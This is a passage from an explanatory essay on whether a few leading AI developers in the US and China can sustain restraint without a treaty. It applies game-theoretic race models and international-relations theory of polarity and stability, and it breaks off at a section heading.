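# Stability among a Few Leading AI Developers without a Binding Treaty

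## The leading AI developers and what stability means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far. In December 2026 there are five in the United States and slightly more in China, with the Chinese companies roughly half a year behind. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and no treaty limits how fast they may develop AI. Whether such a field can stay stable is a question partly for game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and partly for international relations theory, whose scholars have spent decades studying rivals with no higher authority over them.

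### The companies and the governments above them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with 65 points in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the top in October than at any time since February. Meta also scores above every Chinese rival. The remaining American developer is xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese industry profile from August 2026, counted xAI among America's four AI giants and left Meta out, so which companies count as leaders is partly a matter of judgment. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस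 हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November, twelve of them in the final six weeks.

In China, the leading developers are three technology giants, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* names DeepSeek and Zhipu among the startups. Another startup, Moonshot AI, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index in November, the highest of any Chinese model. Most of these companies release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they can't take back a released capability, whatever they promise later. Amazon and Microsoft are borderline cases. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Amazon has released an open-weight model and that Microsoft is investing in its own models.

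The two governments that matter most, those of China and the United States, have different relationships with their AI companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party controls China's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from the state's. He finds no such settled relationship in the United States. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. Congress has not yet given any agency general authority over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress on 4 December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department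 and let the government block dangerous models. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### A game on two levels

Competition occurs both between companies within a state and between states. A treaty is an agreement between states, so it directly binds only states, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek could sign one. It would apply to a company only when the company's own government turned it into domestic law, a licence condition or an order.

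The absence of a treaty therefore matters more for some pairs of rivals than for others. The US government could impose the same limit on the pace of AI development at OpenAI and Anthropic without any other country's agreement, and the Chinese government could do the same for Alibaba and DeepSeek. But no common authority governs both OpenAI and DeepSeek, or both the US and Chinese governments.

Analysts disagree about how tightly competition with China limits American companies' ability to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects that did not slow would otherwise pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that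 American companies have more room to slow down because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might barely move. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. The argument depends on its estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from following American developers, which outsiders can only infer.

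Some proposals combine the levels. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would jointly enforce standards that keep military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join for commercial reasons, such as access to lucrative markets.

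### What "stability" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether the AI field is stable comes from the word itself, which covers at least three different conditions.

*Survival stability* means that no party disappears and none comes to dominate. This is the oldest usage of "stability" in the study of states. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) examined how the number of powers affects it, and defined a stable system as one that probably keeps its essential characteristics: no nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not break out. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) made a finer distinction, calling an international system stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty, and "resource stable" when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

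These definitions assume that states care most about survival and that a state's end is a calamity. Companies, however, merge, sell themselves and go bankrupt, and their staff and models carry on under another name. xAI stopped being a separate company when it joined SpaceX, and the race among developers went on as before. The part of the definition about dominance does apply to companies, since a single company far ahead of the others would alarm its competitors and, quite possibly, its own government.

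*Restraint stability* is the condition in which mutual restraint is a game-theoretic equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by abandoning it alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by going to the other shop alone. One friend still gets the shop they like less, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. The concept applies to companies just as it does to states, provided that one gets the companies' payoffs right.

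*Crisis stability* is the condition in which no confrontation ends in an attack and no development effort ends in disaster. Security scholars usually focus on attacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, trace the idea to a joint American and Soviet statement of 1990, which sought to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) able to defeat a nuclear deterrent would tempt a rival to bomb data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, thinks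 that belief may matter more than fact, because a government that fears a disarming strike may attack first even if its fear is unfounded. Companies have no armies, so only states would carry out such an attack, although the targets would be company buildings. But a disaster caused by an uncontrolled AI system can start inside a single company.

A field can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms whose AI capabilities may outrun a steadily advancing level of safety. Once they do, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low enough relative to the profits, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed forever. Suppose the two start level and each finds racing worth a constant 5 percent yearly risk of disaster. Neither firm overtakes the other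 or gains by slowing down alone, so in any given year the field looks like a steady duopoly. But the chance of disaster within twenty years is 1 − e<sup>−0.05 × 20</sup>, or about 63 percent. This race has survival stability while it lasts, but almost no crisis stability.

### Binding, non-binding and self-enforcing

An agreement is *binding* when breaking it has legal consequences that someone other than the parties can impose. A contract that a court will enforce is binding, and a rule that a regulator imposes on every company at once works the same way. A *non-binding* agreement has no such enforcer. A company that breaks a public pledge may lose its reputation, staff or customers, but no judge will order it to comply. *Self-enforcing restraint* needs no enforcer because each party would be worse off if it broke the restraint. Two developers may both hold back without any agreement, or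 even any communication, if each expects that speeding up would cause the other to do the same.

A non-binding promise can also be self-enforcing, in which case it works as well as a contract. Otherwise, it lasts only until a party is seriously tempted to break it. Treaties between great powers are legally binding, but no one can compel the United States or China to obey them, so in practice they too must be largely self-enforcing. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model states without any outside mechanism to enforce agreements and ask when self-interest alone preserves each state's sovereignty. A treaty could constrain companies more effectively than states, since each government can enforce it at home through its courts and police.

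Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed that the apparent lull at the frontier in August 2026 was not based on any formal agreement to pause or slow down.

### Two games and a dilemma

Whether restraint can last without outside enforcement depends on the payoffs, and two small games show the main possibilities. In both, developers A and B each choose between racing and pacing, which means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

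**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace.

**Stag hunt**

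| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here A's best reply to pacing is pacing (4 against 3), and its best reply to racing is racing, so there are two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a player in the stag hunt defects only out of fear that the partner will, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma also has greed as a motive. Writers on AI often call the stag hunt a trust dilemma.

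If A thinks B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from pacing and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so A should pace when p is at least one half. Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs for two states: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

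The two games also need different remedies. As Katzke and Futerman point out, verification changes only what each side can know about the other, not the payoffs. That may be enough in a stag hunt. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, verification achieves nothing, and cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for racing. If the game repeats, the prospect of retaliation can also change them.

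Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the prisoner's dilemma to companies and countries alike. Katzke and Futerman disagree about states. They argue that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal government at home, so a state confident that its rival would abstain should want to abstain too. Without that confidence, a state may still build. In their example, a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, will build its own.

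Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the states consider a catastrophe compared with the value of winning safely. If they consider it mild by that comparison, racing is the only stable outcome. If they consider it worse, the situation becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice. If they consider it worse still, both pause regardless of what the other does. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15 percent is the team's reading of expert surveys that vary widely, so the model is more useful for showing how the outcomes depend on these conditions than for judging which outcome to expect.

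Both papers are about states and assume that states put survival or security near the top of their concerns. A company that falls behind loses market share rather than its independence, so it has less to fear than a state does. It may also have more to gain from racing ahead while others hold back. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. On that assumption, the competition between companies is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the competition between their governments is, although executives who fear for their own lives may not reason like the firms in the model.

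In a *security dilemma*, parties can end up racing even when none of them wants to dominate. Steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less secure, the other responds in kind, and both end up less safe than they began. Amodei may sincerely want the democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down, but the export controls that serve this aim can easily look like a bid for supremacy in Beijing. Companies can fall into the same pattern, even without weapons, when one speeds up so that a careful developer will be in front and its competitors see only that it has sped up.

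### Where the theory of states might fail

International relations theory begins from anarchy, which Ordeshook and colleagues define as a system where all authority and all restraints on action arise from within. OpenAI and DeepSeek face each other in something like that condition, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not, because the US government could restrain both. The central question is therefore whether findings about parties with no authority above them apply to companies that have governments above them but no treaty between those governments.

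Whether the leading AI developers compete under anarchy, meaning without a common authority to enforce rules, may depend on whether governments use the power they have. If the US government set and enforced a limit on the pace of AI development, competition among American developers would become a matter of ordinary regulation, and only competition across borders would remain anarchic. As long as it does not, American developers must treat each other much as states do, except that any of them can lobby the government to set and enforce rules.

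## When it pays a developer to race and when to hold back

The two small games in the previous section start from assumed payoffs. Economists and philosophers have built larger models that derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as how much progress adds to profits and how fast safety research catches up. The results differ on whether competing developers can restrain themselves. Much of the difference depends on whether a developer that slows down alone makes a disaster less likely.

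### Trading safety for speed

The oldest of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

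A team that slightly lowers its safety level is more likely to finish first, but its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The team keeps lowering its safety level until the gain and the loss balance, and that point depends on what the teams know about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the model predicts full safety and no disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The chance of disaster is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

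Letting teams know each other's capabilities is dangerous here because a leader cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Letting teams know each other's capabilities can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

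The safest case, total ignorance, seemed fairly realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers who publish benchmark scores with every release can't return to that ignorance. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. No team can respond to another's slowdown by slowing down itself, so self-enforcing restraint can't develop.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

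Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. Safety advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, and a firm is pacing when its speed equals g.

A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while capability exceeds safety. The hazard, or the rate at which such a disaster occurs, either stays constant or rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. Only the leading firm's position affects the risk. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because safety still has to catch up with existing capabilities.

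Until a disaster occurs, firm i earns a profit of exp(αA<sub>i</sub> − βA<sub>j</sub>) at each moment, where j is its rival. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, which is (1 − g)(α − β) faster, but a disaster may end those profits. With a constant hazard, racing together beats pacing together exactly when the hazard is smaller than this extra growth. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant disaster rate that would give racing the same value.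 Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

Below the first cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races forever always gets at least the payoff of mutual racing. Its rival cannot overtake it, so the danger is no greater than in a mutual race, and if the rival is slower, the firm earns more profit. So if mutual racing is worth more than mutual pacing, either firm will abandon pacing, whatever the other does.

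The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to the safe speed means giving up growth of (1 − g)α. The leader loses the full benefit of its own extra progress, because its rival's progress hurts it equally either way. In exchange, it avoids the hazard for as long as its lead lasts. When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile, so universal racing is not an equilibrium, while pacing is.

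Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria. Each firm prefers mutual pacing but does best to race if its rival always races. This is the stag hunt again, with payoffs that now come from profits and risk.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The model has no fixed unit of time, but these numbers are easier to interpret if one unit is ten years. A firm's own racing then raises its profit at 20 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers that profit at 10 percent a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh use r = 3 with these values, or a discount rate of 30 percent a year. The table gives the value of each course for firms that start level, in multiples of current annual profit.

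| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing only |
| 0.9 (9% a year) | 4.00 | 3.45 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

These parameters are illustrations rather than estimates. The first cutoff equals the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together, so the more profitable progress is, the more danger profit-maximising firms will accept. If racing added 30 percentage points to annual profit growth, they would race at any effective hazard below 30 percent a year.

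In the middle region, the choice can be close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If that firm paces until its rival draws level and then has to resume racing, it earns 3.40 times its current annual profit, compared with 3.45 if it races from the start. The difference is less than 2 percent, so a fairly small inducement might persuade such a firm to slow down first.

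Restraint also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the hazard is 9 percent a year whenever capability exceeds safety, and the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, they will pause for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about fifteen months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced forever if they had started at the threshold. Firms that race for too long first can therefore lose the chance of self-enforcing restraint.

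It is hard to say which region real developers occupy, but two chief executives have described something like the middle one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer such a pause. If they meant it, they would not break a mutual pause merely because they could gain by it. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and an executive who intended to race regardless would have had good reason to say the same.

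### How the threat of a race can prevent one

So far, each firm's strategy has depended only on current capabilities and the state of safety. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on what the firms have done before. The simplest is a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace until either stops pacing, and then both race forever.

A threat like this works only if the firms would carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh show that they would if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, since racing is then the best response to a rival that races. No credible threat is more severe, because any firm can secure the payoff of mutual racing by racing. If the hazard stays within that limit, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together at every level of capability they would reach. This result holds for a wide range of profit functions,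 not just the exponential one.

With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, a firm that sped up would reduce the value of its future from 4.00 to 3.45 times its annual profit. It would gain nothing in the meantime, because its rival would respond at once. Real developers learn of each other's progress late, which weakens the threat of a response (see the section on checking rivals).

A threat to punish a breach forever is also open to doubt because both firms would still be better off returning to pacing afterward, provided that capability had not run too far ahead of safety. If their chief executives could talk to each other, they would be tempted to forgive, and a firm that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating. A milder threat, such as racing for a year and then offering to stop, might be more believable and would do less damage if one firm had merely misread the other.

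### Patience and safety research

Both patience and faster safety research make pacing easier to sustain. Patience matters when the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because the most dangerous years of a race then come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. A firm that urgently needs to raise money counts as impatient here, even if its managers care about the distant future.

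Faster safety research makes a race less dangerous, which encourages racing, but it also reduces the growth a firm gives up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong, assuming the hazard does not rise ever more steeply as the gap grows. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.3, firms that could only race before could then also sustain pacing. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, universal racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

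The model assumes that safety advances at a rate, g, that doesn't depend on what the developers do, but in reality they do much of the safety research themselves. If a developer that paced moved its spare researchers and chips to safety, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. But if safety researchers learn most from studying the newest models, pacing might slow their work, and a fall in g from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Shared safety findings also protect rivals, so each developer has some reason to leave the work to others.

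### When slowing down alone changes nothing

For Fudenberg and Koh, more danger makes restraint more likely. *Strategic Preemption under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, from 2025, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the payoffs, where V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, I is the cost of the project and D is the cost of ruin:

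- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players suffer the loss from ruin, D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D.

Suppose AGI has value V and is safe with probability 0.85, the follower gets a fifth of that value, and the project costs 1. If ruin means a loss of 10, each player prefers leading to following once V passes about 2, but the leader can expect a net gain only once V passes about 3.7. If ruin means a loss of 20, the threshold for a net gain rises to about 5.9, while the threshold for preferring to lead stays at about 2. When V is between the two thresholds, each player races to deploy AGI even though it expects a net loss, because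 otherwise the other player would deploy it with the same risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explained in a research summary from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that this could explain why firms ask for industry-wide rules, which would reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety for speed.

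In the preemption model, a developer that holds back gives up the prize without removing the danger, because a rival builds the same system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back does reduce the danger until its rival catches up. Real developers fall between these cases, depending on how far behind the next developer is and how much it learns from the leader. If Chinese developers progress largely by following American AI systems, as ChinaTalk argued, American restraint reduces the danger more than the six-month gap would suggest.

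All these models also assume that a disaster harms everyone. If it harmed only the developer that caused it, the loss would reduce only the leader's payoff and would no longer cancel out. Smaller accidents probably work that way to some extent, since a company whose model leaks customer data can expect to face lawsuits and lose customers. Developers therefore have stronger competitive reasons to prevent modest accidents than the largest ones.

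Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long because each would rather learn from its rivals' experiments. Firms that wait to learn from rivals need not be concerned about safety, so a lull in releases is weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

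### Four worlds for two states

Roussel and colleagues model a game between two states in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They sort the game's stable outcomes into four "worlds". Which world the states are in depends on how large the leader's advantage is and how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the last column, one state has a lead that would give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice.

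| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe if the states are level | Cost of catastrophe if one leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When the states are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a state will pause while its rival races only if the catastrophe is almost nine times as bad. Anyone who thinks that losing control of a superintelligence could mean human extinction would probably put the ratio well above nine. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present, because it depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. They take the safety summits and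 institutes created since 2023 as signs that governments now think it would be worse than they used to. That evidence is rather thin, since a government can fund a safety institute and still race.

Subversion occurs because a laggard has little to lose. The leader will probably win if both states are careful, so cutting safety is the laggard's best chance of winning. A larger lead can therefore make the laggard more reckless, even though it seems to give the leader room to slow down.

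If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, a mutual pause between evenly matched states also becomes easier to sustain, and is stable at a cost of about 0.8 rather than 1.6. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable has a similar effect, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

These results are for states, which can lose more in a catastrophe than they could gain by winning. A company that cares only about its own profits cannot lose more than all of them, so in this model its cost of catastrophe is zero. At that cost, two evenly matched companies would sustain a mutual pause only if second place were worth at least 61 percent of first place. Second place might be worth that much in an ordinary market with room for several suppliers. But developers who expect the first superintelligence to take the whole market would value second place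 at less than that, and they would race unless something other than profit held them back.

### Stopping for good

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can slow down and speed up again as it likes. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh assume there that the danger comes from advancing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

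Suppose each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from progress. The race then always ends no later than the point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival already had. At that point, each firm knows that the other will follow if it stops, so neither needs a threat or a promise from the other, and neither has a reason to continue.

Rivalry still pushes the technology further than a single developer would take it. In one example, firms compete for shares of a growing prize. A firm whose rival never started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, but two equally advanced firms continue until it reaches 0.80. Each firm always acts as if its rival were about to stop, so it keeps overestimating what a little more progress will earn.

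This conclusion depends on each firm learning quickly that its rival has stopped. If the rival learns too late, the firm that stops first may fall too far behind, and there is then an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. The assumption that stopping is permanent is also strong. A company can stop a training run, but it can't easily convince anyone that it will never start another, and a rival that expects it to resume has less reason to stop.

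### When one developer thinks the danger is small

Nearly all these models assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous racing is, but AI researchers disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as a permanent loss of human control. The rest put the chance lower. Developers drawn from that field could easily disagree just as much.

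Suppose two firms have the profits in the earlier example, with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent a year. Firm A estimates the effective hazard at 3 percent and firm B estimates it at 9 percent, and each knows the other's estimate. Firm A values racing at 4.35 times its annual profit and pacing at only 4.00, so it races whatever B does. Firm B would much prefer that both firms pace, but because A is certain to race, B's best response is to race too. Firm A's lower estimate is therefore enough to start a race that B considers a serious mistake.

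If B believed the hazard was 12 percent, it would slow down while it was ahead, but only until A caught up. After that, A would determine how dangerous the field was, and B would only lose profit by staying slow. With more than two firms, the most optimistic firm that can reach the frontier sets the level of danger for all of them.

The same thing can happen between states. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all race between equals, a state that considers a catastrophe only as bad as victory is good will race whatever its rival does, because that ratio of 1 is below the first threshold of 1.6. A rival that puts the ratio at 5 would have matched a pause, but it matches the race instead. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to future work. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own probability of doom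 and see how the game changes, but each reader enters only one probability, and two developers may hold different ones.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to modelling the problem. In the model, each firm fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A sane rival that considered the danger negligible would behave the same way, so the results also indicate how much a cautious firm must trust its rival to take the danger seriously.

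They find three levels of trust, where trust is the chance a firm sees that its rival is reasonable. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At the middle level, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is small and falls quickly as trust increases. In their main numerical example, news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, and the middle level begins at about 9 percent and the high level at about 17 percent. These figures are low because the example combines a very high hazard with slow discounting, which makes an endless race extremely unattractive. Firms facing a smaller danger would need more trust.

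Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. When trust is at the intermediate level, two firms may be willing to stop at the same moment, but if news travels quickly, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. If the odds that the rival is reasonable are about 1 to 11, simultaneous stopping fails once the average delay drops below roughly 2.3 units of time. Stopping becomes reliable again only when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then count on a reasonable rival to follow quickly. Armstrong and colleagues warned instead about news of who is ahead, because a leader cuts corners when it learns that a rival is close behind.

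A race that begins with disagreement about the danger needs a different remedy from one that begins with fear of being cheated. Better monitoring would show firm A that B was pacing, but A would still race because it thinks the danger is low. Evidence about the danger might work if it persuaded A, although A's low estimate also justifies the more profitable course, and outsiders can't easily tell whether A sincerely believes it. A penalty would work even if the firms still disagreed. In the example, A gains 5 percentage points of annual profit growth from mutual racing and considers the risk equivalent to losing 3 points, so a charge that took more than 2 points off the growth of racing firms would make pacing the better choice even by A's own estimate.

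## How the number of developers and the gaps between them matter

Most models in the previous section have two players, but about ten companies in the United States and China train AI models at or near the frontier. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether more players make a system safer. They call the number of leading powers in a system its *polarity*. A bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more.

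### Two powers or many

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the world was safest with two major powers. He made the argument in 1964 and again in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. When there are many powers, he wrote, nobody can be sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat, and an aggressive leader can hope that his opponents will fail to unite. German leaders hoped for this before both world wars. With only two powers, each knows whom to watch and responds promptly to every unsettling event. Waltz (2000) added that the relative strength of states becomes harder to judge as their number grows.

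Two powers tend instead to overreact, because each readily sees its own loss as the other's gain. Waltz considered overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on unnecessary weapons and perhaps leads to limited wars, whereas miscalculation can bring the great powers themselves to war.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in 1964. A system of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict, and a state with nine rivals can give each only a ninth on average. Their other reason, as Wayman describes it in *Bipolarity and War*, was that with more powers, an enemy on one issue becomes an ally on another, so lasting hostility is less likely. But Deutsch and Singer expected even multipolar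 systems to destroy themselves in the long run, and hoped mainly that a move away from two blocs would gain time.

Wayman tested both views on wars between 1816 and 1965. He distinguished a system where two states hold most of the power from one where alliances have formed two hostile camps. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz would expect, but more likely when there were two camps, as Deutsch and Singer would expect. Only the first pattern also appears in the nineteenth century. These are correlations from a single stretch of history, but they suggest that the two views were partly about different things. Richard Rosecrance had already proposed combining the advantages of bipolar and multipolar systems in a "bi-multipolar" arrangement, which Haas describes in *International Subsystems* (1970).

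Neither argument applies neatly to AI developers. Waltz could tolerate overreaction because he thought it did fairly little harm. But if two developers speed up in response to each other's every advance, their overreaction is the race that restraint is supposed to prevent. Deutsch and Singer assume that a state has to direct its hostility at particular rivals, whereas a developer that speeds up puts pressure on all its rivals at once, without dividing its attention among them. More pairs of developers may even make restraint harder, since in each pair one developer might suspect the other of cheating.

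The number of powers to count is also unclear. There are two leading governments, but at least three companies near the top and several more close behind. Motin, in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024), argues that a system of exactly three powers probably has its own dynamics, but finds no modern example. History therefore offers little help in predicting what would happen if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pulled far ahead of the other developers.

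### How long a developer can cheat unnoticed

Economists have studied a closer parallel, in which firms would all earn more by competing less but have no contract to stop them from competing. They usually model it as a repeated game.

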